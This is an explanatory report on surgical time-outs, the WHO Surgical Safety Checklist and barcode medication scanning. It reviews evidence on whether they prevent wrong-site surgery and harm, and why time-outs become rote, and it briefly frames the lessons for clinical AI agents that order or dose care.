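# Final checks before a medical act: what surgical time-outs and barcode scanning imply for AI systems that order, dose or schedule care

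## What is a final check in medicine, and how does it work?

A final check in medicine is a check that staff make immediately before an act that is hard to undo, and they can stop the act if the check fails. The two best known are the time-out and the barcode scan. In a time-out, the surgical team pauses before the incision and confirms the patient, the procedure and the site. In barcode medication administration (BCMA), a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and software compares both with the doctor's order. If they do not match, the software warns the nurse before the patient receives the drug.

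### One operation and one dose

*Mark My Limb* (Jacott and O'Leary, 2004) describes an operation on a patient's lower leg. The surgeon marked the correct leg before the patient went to the operating room, where the staff laid the patient face down and gave the anaesthetic. The team then held its time-out, and everyone confirmed the procedure. A nurse began to scrub the patient's leg, but the anaesthesiologist felt that something was wrong. He made sure the patient was stable, looked at the chart and found that the nurse had scrubbed the wrong leg. He stopped the procedure, the team prepared the other leg, and the operation went well.

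Jacott and O'Leary blame an improper time-out, which should have confirmed the site and the patient's position as well as the name of the operation. But the scrubbing came after the time-out, so the team may also have agreed on the correct leg and then gone to the wrong one. Either way, the error came to light because one person went back to the chart.

*An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* reports an example of a check on a drug dose from a ward in a UK teaching hospital, where researchers watched nurses at work. A patient had been prescribed co-amoxiclav, an antibiotic, as an injection, but the nurse picked out tablets. When the nurse scanned them, the software gave a warning, and the nurse fetched the injection.

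At that moment, the nurse is trying to meet the traditional "five rights": the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. Nursing schools have taught them since at least the Second World War, and according to ECRI's *The Myth of the Five Rights for Safe Medication Administration*, nobody knows where they came from. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) quotes Judy Smetzer of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), who criticizes the five rights for setting goals without offering a procedure for reaching them. Barcode scanning is one attempt to supply that procedure.

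### The Universal Protocol

The time-out began as advice. In 1995 a Florida hospital amputated the wrong leg of a patient, and the case became the first entry in a database of serious events kept by the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. O'Leary (2004), who was the Commission's president at the time, describes what followed in *The Universal Protocol*. In 1998 the Commission issued an alert recommending that hospitals verify the patient and procedure beforehand, mark the site on the skin and hold a time-out. Reports of wrong-site surgery then rose from 16 in 1998 to 58 in 2001, according to *Once more, with feeling*, a news article on the Commission's second alert. That alert, issued in December 2001, also seemed to change little.

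So the Commission made the advice compulsory by writing the three measures into its safety goals for 2003, and it called a summit of professional bodies that May. The participants concluded that no single measure was enough and that no procedure should go ahead without verification, according to the APSF Newsletter's *Wrong Site Surgery Summit Plans Universal Protocol* (2003). The Universal Protocol took effect on 1 July 2004, and a hospital with a pattern of non-compliance can lose its accreditation. O'Leary acknowledged that the Commission did not know how common the problem was. A rise in reports could reflect more errors or just more reporting.

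The protocol still has its original three parts. Its current wording is in the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025). These replaced the older safety goals in January 2026 and, as OR Manager (2025) noted, added no new requirements.

*Verification before the procedure.* Staff confirm the correct procedure, patient and site, with the patient's help where possible. They use a standard list to check that the consent form, the labelled images and any implants or blood are at hand. *Mark the site and take time out before surgery begins* reproduces the original protocol's stated purpose, which was that the documents should also agree with each other, with the patient's expectations and with the team's understanding.

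*Marking the site.* The practitioner who is accountable for the procedure, and who will be present for it, marks the skin wherever more than one location is possible. The mark must remain visible after staff have cleaned and draped the patient. It records a decision made with the patient while awake, so staff can still check it when the patient can usually no longer speak. Stahel, Mehler and colleagues (2009), in *The 5th anniversary of the "Universal Protocol"*, warn against marking the correct side with an X, because a colleague may take it to mean "not this side".

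A surgical time-out takes place immediately before the incision. A designated team member starts it, and everyone taking part in the procedure joins in. They must agree on the patient's identity, the site and the procedure. The hospital documents that the time-out took place. If a different person then performs a second procedure on the same patient, the team holds another time-out.

### The Surgical Safety Checklist

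The World Health Organization's 2008 Surgical Safety Checklist is broader. In its implementation manual, WHO (2009) divides the operation into three phases and puts one person, often the circulating nurse, in charge of the list.

Before anaesthesia, the coordinator confirms the patient's identity, the surgical site, the procedure and consent, checks that the site is marked, and asks about the anaesthetic equipment, allergies, the airway and the risk of heavy blood loss. Before the incision, everyone gives their name and role, and the team confirms the patient, the operation and the incision site. This is the time-out, extended to cover whether the patient has had antibiotics within the last 60 minutes, whether the images are on display, and what each profession is worried about. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms which operation the team performed, the counts of sponges,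 needles and instruments, and the labels on any specimens.

The manual says each phase should take no more than a minute, with answers spoken aloud. It suggests wording such as "Does everyone agree that this is patient X", after which the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurse each confirm individually. It also cautions that the goal "is not rote recitation". Stahel and colleagues object to the longer format, arguing that antibiotics and similar items distract from confirming the right patient and the right site.

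### The parts of a final check

A spoken time-out and a beep from a scanner look very different, but the same parts are in both.

| Part | Time-out | Barcode scan |
|---|---|---|
| Intended act | The incision the surgeon is about to make | The dose the nurse is about to give |
| Reference record | Consent form, chart, images, mark on the skin | The order in the electronic record |
| Comparison | Questions and answers aloud | Matching of codes |
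| Who compares | The procedure team | Software, after the nurse scans |
| On a mismatch | The team stops and settles the difference | The software warns, and the nurse corrects or overrides |
| Record of the check | A note that the time-out took place | An entry for the dose, with the nurse's identity |

The reference record is whatever the check treats as true. If that record is wrong, a flawless comparison will approve the wrong act. For example, if the consent form names the wrong side, a surgical team can carry out the time-out correctly and still agree to operate on that side. Stahel and colleagues estimate that 20 to 30 percent of wrong-site and wrong-patient procedures originate before the patient enters the hospital, in a clinic note that names the wrong side, a mislabelled X-ray or a mix-up between two people with similar names.

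When a check finds a mismatch, what happens next depends on who may stop the act. The WHO manual gives the coordinator that power and warns that using it may "alienate or irritate" colleagues. *Time-out* (Berlinger and Dietz, 2016) explains the pause partly as a support for nurses, students and junior doctors, who would otherwise have to interrupt a senior surgeon on their own initiative. The original protocol also expected hospitals to have a way to reconcile different answers during the time-out, according to the summary in *Pathologist performed fine needle aspirations & implementation of JCAHO Universal Protocol* (Siddiqui, 2007). The 2026 rules require agreement but contain no procedure for disagreement.

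Hospitals decide for themselves how much to write down about a time-out. A nurse or anaesthetist usually makes the entry because the surgeon is already wearing sterile gloves. The entry is evidence that a time-out happened, but only weak evidence that anyone compared anything.

### What a check can catch

In an execution error, someone chooses the right act but carries it out wrongly, as with the co-amoxiclav tablets. In a decision error, someone chooses the wrong act. Suppose a doctor orders daily methotrexate for a patient with arthritis who should take it weekly. The nurse scans the wristband and the tablets, both match the order, and the patient gets an overdose. Research on drug errors often excludes such cases by definition. *Critical Care Nurses' Perception of Medication Administration Errors in Kelantan, Malaysia*, for instance, defines an administration error as a deviation from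 the prescriber's order, the manufacturer's instructions or the institution's policy. Under that definition, a nurse who gives a wrong dose exactly as the doctor ordered it may have made no error.

Hospitals can guard against the methotrexate mistake when the drug is ordered. ISMP recommends that ordering systems default to a weekly dose and impose a hard stop on every daily order until someone verifies a suitable cancer diagnosis. A hard stop is a block that the user cannot simply dismiss, though some let the user continue after a substantial step, such as a call to a pharmacist, according to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*. A soft stop is a warning that the user can click away, as with many allergy alerts. Both have drawbacks. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites figures showing that clinicians override between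 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. It also mentions an alert close to a hard stop that caused clinically important delays in treatment.

Adding a second person helps only if that person can be right when the first is wrong. The second check should therefore be independent, using different information or reasoning so that it is less likely to miss the first person's errors. MacDowell, Cabri and Davis (2021), in *Medication Administration Errors*, describe the standard version, in which a second nurse evaluates a high-risk drug completely separately. A nurse who recalculates a child's dose from the child's weight can catch a colleague's arithmetic error, which she is more likely to overlook if she just reads through the colleague's calculation. But if both nurses take the same wrong weight from the chart, they will agree on the same wrong dose even if they calculate it separately.

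The base rate is how often a wrong act reaches the check. For wrong-site surgery it is very low, though nobody knows how low. *The Inside of a Time Out* (Feldman, 2008) gives published estimates from 1 in 5,000 operations to 1 in 113,000. A team that operates 500 times a year would see one case in ten years at the higher rate and one in more than two centuries at the lower rate. The lower estimate is based on malpractice claims, and many wrong-site operations never lead to a claim. Both estimates also leave out near misses, in which the error is caught in time, as a check is meant to do. Still, almost every time-out will confirm what the team already believed.

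When errors are rare, false alarms make a final check harder to tolerate. On the UK ward, nurses scanned 243 doses and got 14 warnings. One warning was for the co-amoxiclav error. The other 13 had causes such as a barcode the system could not identify or a dose of half a tablet.

### Why the check comes last

A check can catch only errors made before it takes place. Feldman notes that some hospitals held the time-out before anaesthesia, when the anaesthetist's attention is on that patient, but a team can still make a mistake between then and the incision. New York State therefore required the time-out immediately before the incision. The wrong-leg case shows that even a short gap is risky, since scrubbing a leg is enough to allow a new error.

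The other reason is that there are few later chances to catch an error. An incision starts a chain of fast, dependent steps that nobody can simply stop. About a third of harmful drug events in hospital arise while someone is giving the dose, and staff catch fewer than 2 percent of these before the dose is complete, according to *Efficiency and Usability of a Near Field Communication-Enabled Tablet for Medication Administration*.

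But the last moment is a bad time to discover a problem. Feldman describes a 65-year-old man about to have an aortic aneurysm repaired, whose notes recorded an allergy to contrast dye. A physician assistant had written that he should get hydrocortisone first, but nobody ordered it. On the day of surgery, the anaesthesiologist meant to ask the surgeon about the allergy. But the hospital had just begun to track delays, and he and his resident put the patient to sleep before he had done so. The anaesthesiologist then left to deal with another patient. At the time-out, a nurse raised the allergy. Everyone looked at the resident, who answered haltingly, and the surgeons quickly decided to give hydrocortisone and go ahead. The patient had no reaction.

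The team found the problem during the check, but by then the plan was hard to change. The patient was unconscious and could not describe his allergy, the anaesthesiologist who had doubts was out of the room, and stopping would have meant waking the patient without the operation he still needed. An early check makes it easier to change the plan but misses anything that goes wrong afterwards. The WHO checklist includes both early and late checks. Staff ask about allergies before anaesthesia and confirm the site again before the incision.

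### Clinical AI agents

A clinical AI agent is an AI system that can itself place an order, set a dose or change a booking, rather than only suggest these actions to a doctor. Such an agent can make decision errors and execution errors, as people can, and its orders may reach a patient without a team ever pausing to check them. Someone has to decide what to compare the agent's intended act with, who or what makes the comparison, and what can stop the act. Hospitals have more than twenty years of experience with those choices in surgery and at the bedside. The question is how much of that experience applies to AI systems that renew prescriptions, set doses or book care with little or no human review, and what it implies for them.

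## Does the time-out before surgery reduce wrong-site operations and other harm?

The time-out may well reduce wrong-site operations, but nobody has shown that it does, because surgeons make this mistake so rarely that no study has been large enough to tell. Deaths and complications are far more common, and researchers have compared their rates before and after hospitals adopted the WHO's Surgical Safety Checklist, which includes a time-out. The results conflict, and even the favorable ones are weak evidence for the time-out itself, because the checklist also covers antibiotics, equipment and team briefings.

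### How often surgeons operate on the wrong site

In the best-known estimate, from Massachusetts, Kwaan and colleagues found 1 wrong-site operation in 112,994 between 1985 and 2004, according to *Incidence, patterns, and prevention of wrong-site surgery* (2008), a summary on PSNet, the patient safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. That rate excludes spine operations. Counting all 40 cases they found among 2,826,367 operations would give about 1 in 71,000.

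Hempel and colleagues reviewed studies published after the Universal Protocol took effect. The median estimate for wrong-site surgery was about 1 in 100,000, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Wrong-site surgery, retained surgical items, and surgical fires* (2016). This is almost the same as the Massachusetts rate, but the two figures are not comparable, so they can't show whether the protocol worked. The reviewed studies used different data sources, and their estimates varied widely. The review also selected studies by publication date, so some of the operations may have taken place before the protocol existed.

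Other estimates are much higher. *Innovative Technology System to Prevent Wrong Site Surgery and Capture Near Misses* (Gloystein, Heiges and colleagues, 2020) gives a published range of 0.09 to 4.5 per 10,000 procedures, or 683 to 34,000 cases a year in the United States. Seiden and Barach estimate 1,300 to 2,700 a year, including procedures outside the operating room, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Wrong-side/wrong-site, wrong-procedure, and wrong-patient adverse events*. In the UK, *Urology never events in the United Kingdom* cites 197 reports of wrong-site surgery against 7.81 million orthopaedic procedures from 2012 to 2020, about 1 in 40,000. The published estimates span a fiftyfold range, so even a large improvement would be hard to see.

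### Has it become rarer since 2004?

US hospitals reported 127 wrong surgeries to the Joint Commission in 2024, up 13 percent from 112 in 2023, according to the Commission's *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025). They reported 94 in 2020, 118 in 2021 and 89 in 2022. Reporting is voluntary, and the Commission warns against using these numbers to draw conclusions about frequency or trends.

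A small change in reporting could account for the whole increase from 112 reports in 2023 to 127 in 2024. *Machine Learning Approach to Identifying Wrong-Site Surgeries* cites an estimate that only 2 percent of serious events reach the Commission. If that is right, the 112 reports stood for 5,600 events, and the same number of events in 2024 would have produced 127 reports if hospitals had reported 2.3 percent of them. The count also can't be converted into a rate, because it includes nerve blocks and pain injections, which made up a third of the wrong-side cases, and nobody knows how many of those procedures hospitals perform. In Britain, reports of serious errors in urology rose after NHS England tightened its reporting process in 2015, and the researchers who counted them think the new process was probably the reason.

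The Commission's reviewers list a missing or incomplete time-out among the leading contributors to wrong surgery. This is limited evidence of whether time-outs work, because a time-out that catches the error leaves no event to report.

By contrast, Bettis, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events*, found that US malpractice payment reports for "wrong body part" fell by an average of 3.6 percent a year from 2004 to 2025, a total drop of more than half. But malpractice payments of every kind also became less common, and the "wrong body part" share of all reports shrank by only about a sixth. Comparing these figures with earlier years is difficult because the data bank changed its reporting form in 2004, the same year the Universal Protocol took effect. Bettis and colleagues do not treat their figures as a measure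 of how often the error happens, and they do not attribute the decline to any cause.

The most encouraging trend comes from US Veterans Health Administration hospitals, where researchers had a count of procedures and could calculate a rate. In *Assessment of Incorrect Surgical Procedures Within and Outside the Operating Room*, Neily, Soncrant and colleagues (2018) report that adverse events fell from 1.74 to 0.47 per 100,000 procedures between 2000 and 2017. These figures include only events that staff chose to report, and the study had no comparison group of hospitals without a time-out.

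Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, looked for studies that could separate the effect of a safety measure from such trends. Its review, *Interventions for reducing wrong-site surgery* (2015), includes only two, both of low quality. Each is an interrupted time series, in which researchers measure a rate several times before and after a change and check whether the rate or its trend shifts when the change takes effect.

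One of them tested education rather than a time-out. Dentists in Taiwan pulled fewer wrong teeth after a training course that used past mistakes as examples.

The other study followed neurosurgery patients at a university hospital in Illinois from 1999 to 2011. The original analysis compared the years before and after the Universal Protocol and found a significant fall in wrong-site surgery. Cochrane reanalysed the figures and found that the rate had been dropping steeply and was already close to zero before the protocol was introduced. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the protocol with that earlier improvement. The additional drop when the protocol was introduced was 0.078 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.176 to a rise of 0.02, so it could easily be chance. The decline then levelled off because so few errors were left.

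### Could the protocol have prevented the known cases?

Kwaan and colleagues obtained medical records for 13 of the Massachusetts cases and judged that the Universal Protocol might have prevented eight of them, or 62 percent. All 13 had led to malpractice claims, so they may not be typical.

The Joint Commission disputed the conclusion. Richard Croteau, one of its executives, reviewed the cases and said the protocol would have prevented all but one "if it had been followed as it was intended", according to the trade news article *Study: Why are wrong-site surgeries still occurring?* (2006). He also said that 15 to 20 percent of the organizations the Commission inspected were not performing time-outs consistently.

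Both sides used old records to judge what a check would have caught. The protocol became compulsory only at the end of the study period, so the study could not measure its effect in practice. Croteau's argument also applies only to a protocol that everyone follows. If teams often skip part of it, its real effect could be well below 62 percent, even if the full protocol would catch nearly every error.

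### Why nobody has run the trial

A randomised trial could settle the matter if it were large enough. Suppose that 1 operation in 100,000 is at the wrong site and that the time-out halves this. By convention, researchers accept a 5 percent risk of finding an effect that does not exist and want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting one that does. The number of operations they need in each arm is then roughly:

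n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the rate without the time-out (0.00001) and p₂ the rate with it (0.000005). The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent power. The result is about 4.7 million operations per arm, which would include about 47 wrong-site operations without the time-out and about 24 with it.

In Ontario, 101 hospitals performed about 109,000 operations in three months. At that rate, they would need more than 21 years to supply enough patients for both arms of the trial. In practice the trial would have to be even larger, because researchers would probably assign whole hospitals to one arm or the other. Patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient adds less information.

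The size of the trial needed depends on the true rate of wrong-site operations. At the highest published rate, 4.5 per 10,000 operations, about 105,000 operations per arm would be enough. But the researchers would have to find every case reliably, which nobody has managed so far.

Smaller studies cannot answer the question. A German study of 12,390 neurosurgical operations recorded a fall in wrong-sided errors from 0.03 percent to zero, which was far from statistically significant. In an Indian study of 152 patients, wrong-side surgery fell from 1.38 percent to zero. Those percentages fit a single case among 72 patients before the checklist and none among 80 afterwards. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review by de Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016), includes both studies and lists the Indian result as significant, but one case is too few to support that.

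Gloystein and colleagues tested a system that withholds the scalpel blade until the team has completed its time-out. They reported no wrong-site surgery in 487 operations. If wrong-site surgery occurs in 1 in 100,000 operations, about 0.005 cases would be expected in 487 operations even without the system. Zero cases in 487 is also compatible with a true rate as high as 1 in 160. Three of the five authors held equity in the company that makes the system.

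Their more useful result is a list of 17 errors that staff caught before the incision. A nurse checking the patient in before surgery found nine, and the circulating nurse in the operating room found four. One patient needed a new right knee, but the clinic had scheduled the left and the patient had signed a consent form for the left. Staff spotted the discrepancy on the day of surgery and called off the operation. The system stores a recording of the surgeon explaining the plan to the patient, so the team had another record to check besides the incorrect form.

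Wrong-site errors caught before they reach the patient are common enough to study. According to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, Pennsylvania hospitals submitted 427 reports related to wrong-site surgery between June 2004 and December 2006, and more than 40 percent of the errors reached the patient. The rest were stopped first. This is good evidence that hospitals catch wrong-site errors, but it does not establish how many the time-out catches that an earlier check would have missed.

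### Deaths and complications

The case for the WHO checklist began with *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009), a study of eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. It followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent and complications from 11.0 to 7.0 percent. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, complications fell significantly, but the fall in deaths, from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, could have been due to chance.

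The study had no control group. Haynes and colleagues kept it under a year so that general improvements in surgery would have little time to affect the results. They also considered the Hawthorne effect, in which people do better work because they know someone is watching. The fall in complications did not depend on whether a data collector was in the room, but the teams still knew their hospital was in a study.

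Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) used a stronger design in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, a stepped wedge trial in two Norwegian hospitals. Five surgical specialties started using the checklist a few weeks apart, in an order drawn by lot. The researchers could see whether care was improving anyway by looking at the specialties that had not yet started.

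Complications fell from 19.9 percent to 11.5 percent in operations where the team completed all three parts of the checklist. Across all operations after its introduction, including those where teams skipped some or all of it, the rate was 12.4 percent. The 12.4 percent rate is the fairer comparison, because teams may be most likely to skip the checklist when an operation is urgent or going badly. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, but the change was not statistically significant.

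But the mix of patients changed during the trial. Orthopaedic operations rose from 33 to 55 percent of the total, and orthopaedic patients had far fewer complications than heart and chest patients. After adjusting for this and other differences, Haugen and colleagues still found that the odds of a complication were nearly twice as high without the checklist. But that calculation counted only the operations with a complete checklist. Drawing lots to set the order of just five specialties also could not do much to balance the groups.

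The largest test was in Ontario, which began requiring hospitals to publish their checklist use in 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted the checklist with the three months after, covering more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant.

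The checklist may still have reduced deaths modestly in Ontario, since the confidence interval runs from 20 percent lower odds of death to 3 percent higher. That range excludes a halving like the one in the eight-hospital study. Many of the Ontario patients were at low risk, and about 60 percent went home the same day, but deaths did not fall significantly among inpatients or emergency patients either.

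At least one trial has had a concurrent randomised control group. Chaudhary and colleagues studied 700 patients having gastrointestinal surgery in India. De Jager and colleagues report that 10 percent of patients died without the checklist and 5.7 percent with it, although the overall complication rate did not fall significantly.

De Jager and colleagues found similarly mixed results across 25 studies. Complications fell significantly in 10 of the 20 studies that measured them and rose in one. Deaths fell significantly in 4 of 18 and rose in one. Deaths did not fall significantly in any study from a wealthy country, but they did in three-quarters of those from developing countries. Only four of the 25 studies had a concurrent control group.

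Newer publications have done little to improve the quality of the evidence. *Prevalence of adverse events in hip and knee arthroplasties* (2025) found fewer adverse events after two checklists were introduced, but it was another before-and-after comparison. *Safety of surgery* (2024) assessed the meta-analyses that pool such studies. These meta-analyses consistently found fewer complications and deaths with the checklist, but confidence in their results was "critically low" on a standard quality scale.

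### Did Ontario just do it badly?

Defenders of the checklist explain the Ontario results by saying that hospitals ticked the boxes without carrying out the checks. The province required no formal team training. Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 percent of operations, but Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, doubted such near-perfect figures in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

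Urbach and colleagues accept that poor adherence may explain their result. They cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed only 39 percent of their checklists. There, the odds of death fell by 77 percent among patients with a complete checklist and rose among those with none. A team rushing a dying patient into surgery has less time for a checklist, so the patients without one may have been the sickest. Urbach and colleagues think this kind of selection, rather than the checklist itself, explains much of the difference.

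Of the 101 Ontario hospitals, 97 ran some special programme or training when they introduced the checklist, and the province's approach was consistent with the WHO's recommendations, so the rollout was not unusually careless. If that counts as poor implementation, most hospitals would probably do no better under a mandate. The Ontario result is therefore a better guide than the eight-hospital study to what happens when a government orders everyone to use a checklist, even if it is a worse guide to what a committed team can achieve.

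### Verification, reminders or teamwork

Even if the improvements in the eight hospitals and in Norway were real, confirming the patient and the site cannot explain them. Complications in the eight-hospital study fell by 4 per 100 patients, but wrong-site surgery affects perhaps 1 patient in 100,000, so eliminating it would not visibly change the complication rate. In Norway, the complications that became less common included pneumonia, urinary infections and bleeding, which wrong-site surgery does not usually cause.

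Haynes and colleagues also recorded what staff did at each hospital, before and after.

| Hospital | Patient and site confirmed aloud (%) | Antibiotics given appropriately (%) | Complications (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 to 100.0 | 98.1 to 96.9 | 11.6 to 7.0 |
| 2 | 9.5 to 97.2 | 56.9 to 76.9 | 7.8 to 6.3 |
| 3 | 47.1 to 90.1 | 83.8 to 87.7 | 13.5 to 9.7 |
| 4 | 98.9 to 97.6 | 80.0 to 81.8 | 7.5 to 5.5 |
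| 5 | 0.0 to 86.1 | 29.8 to 96.2 | 21.4 to 5.5 |
| 6 | 21.8 to 64.9 | 25.4 to 50.6 | 10.1 to 9.7 |
| 7 | 98.9 to 100.0 | 42.5 to 91.7 | 12.4 to 8.0 |
| 8 | 16.4 to 98.8 | 18.2 to 77.6 | 6.1 to 3.6 |

Complications fell significantly at hospitals 1, 5 and 7. At two of these, staff already confirmed the patient and site aloud in almost every operation before the study began. Hospitals 2 and 8 went from rarely doing this to nearly always doing it, but their complications fell by less.

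Antibiotics are a better candidate. At hospital 5, the share of patients who received them appropriately tripled and surgical infections dropped from 20.5 to 3.6 percent, enough to account for nearly all of the hospital's improvement. At hospital 7, the share more than doubled and infections also fell. Here the checklist reminded staff to do something useful that they had been leaving out, which is a different kind of final check from confirming that the planned operation is the right one. Such reminders may help explain why the benefits look larger in poorer countries, where the hospitals in this study had more omissions to correct.

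Reminders cannot explain the improvement at hospital 1, where staff completed the six measured safety steps for 94.1 percent of patients before the checklist was introduced and 94.2 percent after. A formal team briefing was new there, as it was at all eight hospitals. Haynes and colleagues suggest better teamwork as one cause of the improvement, but they could not measure how often the briefings took place. Urbach and colleagues note that the only other studies to find effects of that size had added team training or a much longer checklist.

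Direct tests of teamwork are less encouraging. De Jager and colleagues describe a British study in which surgical staff took a one-day teamwork course followed by six weeks of coaching. Their patients' complication rate rose from 21.5 to 26.8 percent, while the rate in a comparison group fell slightly. A second British study combined teamwork training with standard operating procedures and found no significant change. In Norway, Haugen and colleagues surveyed staff during their trial and found no improvement in safety culture, though teams reported handling complex situations better with the checklist. Teamwork could still plausibly explain what happened at hospital 1, but so could chance or the effort people make when they know they are being studied.

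## What do surgical teams do during a time-out, and why does it become rote?

Whether a time-out prevents harm depends on what the team does in the minute before the incision. Researchers who watched or filmed that minute found that teams often skip about half the items, though nearly all are recorded as complete. When surgeons at one German hospital deliberately stated a wrong detail, someone objected only about half the time.

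A check is rote when staff perform and record it but it no longer tests whether the act is right. There is good evidence that many time-outs have become at least partly rote. The reasons are much less clear, and some of the most relevant evidence about them comes from laboratory experiments unrelated to surgery.

### Forty-five operations on film

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared what surgical teams did with what they entered in patients' electronic records. The study covered 45 gynaecological operations at Rigshospitalet, a hospital in Copenhagen, between August and October 2021. A system called the OR Black Box captured video and sound in the operating room.

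They used three measures. *Compliance* is whether the team held the time-out between the start of anaesthesia and the incision. *Quality* is the percentage of items said aloud during that period. *Engagement* is the percentage of people in the room who had stopped to pay attention. Anyone opening instruments, putting on gloves or using a phone did not count as engaged.

Compliance was 100 percent, and engagement averaged 77 percent. Quality averaged only 47 percent but was recorded as 95 percent. The median time-out lasted about 42 seconds, and the shortest about 12 seconds.

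| Time-out item | Spoken (of 45) | Recorded as done (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity | 45 | 45 |
| Procedure | 45 | 45 |
| Surgical site | 34 | 45 |
| Surgeon's expected critical events | 31 | 41 |
| Anaesthetic team's expected critical events | 10 | 40 |
| Introductions | 3 | 43 |
| Patient's position | 0 | 43 |
| Sterile field | 0 | 40 |

The teams never skipped the patient's identity or the procedure. They left out the site in 11 operations, which may not matter much for an organ like the uterus that has no left or right. Nobody mentioned the patient's position during a time-out, though Jacott and O'Leary thought it was one of the items that could have prevented the wrong-leg preparation.

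The 47 percent figure understates how much the teams checked, because an item counted only if someone said it aloud at the right time. Staff sometimes discussed the patient's position earlier, before anaesthesia. They also tested the anaesthesia machine before the operation but almost never said so. Even so, the records were wrong about what happened in the time-out. The checklist appeared only on a computer screen, where the circulating nurse ticked the boxes, while a gynaecologist usually did the talking.

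"Quality" is also a generous name for this measure. A team can score 100 percent by reading out every item while nobody compares anything.

### The same gap in other hospitals

*Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same result using the same recording system in 212 operations on blood vessels. Teams reported completing 95.5 percent of the time-out items, but the videos showed that they completed 46.8 percent. *Use of surgical safety checklists in Australian operating theatres* (Giles, Munn and colleagues, 2017) reported 27 percent completion by observation, compared with 86 percent in the medical records.

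*Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* (Brown, Bermingham and colleagues, 2021) reports the most extreme gap. In this hospital audit, patient notes showed 100 percent compliance with the checklist, but observers in the operating room found 3.5 percent. Staff may still have done many of the checks, because a single omission would fail a checklist if the audit counted only fully completed ones. By that rule, the Copenhagen time-outs would have scored zero, since no team spoke more than 75 percent of the items.

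Pickering, Robertson and colleagues (2013) watched 294 operations in five UK hospitals for *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist*. Teams attempted a time-out in 257 of them and communicated all the information in 141, or 48 percent of all operations. The whole team was present for 77 percent of the attempted time-outs, and observers saw active participation in 73 percent.

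One hospital attempted a time-out in 42 percent of operations and another in all of them, and active participation ranged from 15 to 93 percent across hospitals. Surgical specialty made no significant difference to whether teams attempted one. So a hospital's habits probably matter a great deal, and the work does not make poor time-outs inevitable.

### Do teams notice a planted error?

All of these studies measured whether teams went through the items. *The timeout procedure in pediatric surgery* (Muensterer, Kreutz and colleagues, 2020) instead measured how often teams caught seeded errors, which are mistakes that researchers insert deliberately, under safe conditions, to test a check.

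Over 16 months, two senior surgeons at a German children's surgery department deliberately misstated a detail during the time-out in 120 of 1,800 operations. Random lists determined the operations and the type of error, which could be a wrong name, age, gender, allergy, procedure or side. For example, the surgeon might say that a child had no allergies when the records listed one to amoxicillin. The parents had consented, but the rest of the operating team did not know about the study. If nobody objected by the end of the doctors' part of the time-out, the surgeon corrected the error.

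The researchers expected teams to catch more than 90 percent of the errors. The teams caught 65 of 120, or 54 percent (confidence interval 45 to 63 percent). They noticed 77 percent of wrong genders but only 30 percent of wrong ages. They caught the wrong name in 10 of 15 cases, the wrong site or side in 9 of 15, the wrong allergy information in 7 of 14 and the wrong procedure in 7 of 16.

The teams missed errors in name, site, allergy and procedure almost as often as they missed more harmless slips, such as a ten-year-old described as eight. They caught 33 of the 60 errors in the first group and 32 of the 60 errors in age and gender. They went through every item on the list in all 120 operations, so even a complete time-out can miss nearly half of the errors in it.

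The true detection rate could be somewhat higher. The surgeon corrected each error before the nurses' part of the time-out, so nurses had less opportunity to object. Some people may also have noticed the error but assumed the surgeon had misspoken. On the other hand, only the surgeon's spoken statements were wrong. The consent form and the plan were still correct, so anyone who knew the patient could spot the contradiction. A surgeon who sincerely believes the left side is correct might be harder to challenge.

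The study took place in one department. It randomised when errors occurred but did not compare different kinds of time-out, so it shows how often these teams caught an error but not how to help them catch more. Muensterer and colleagues also did not ask anyone why they had stayed silent, so the causes remain unclear.

### Errors are rare

The explanation with the most experimental support is that people stop noticing what they rarely find. In visual search experiments, volunteers look for a target in a series of images, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. When the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Even trained radiologists and airport screeners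 are susceptible to this effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested one possible mechanism in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They gave 60 people a search task in which the target appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials, and measured how often participants' minds wandered. As the title suggests, they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

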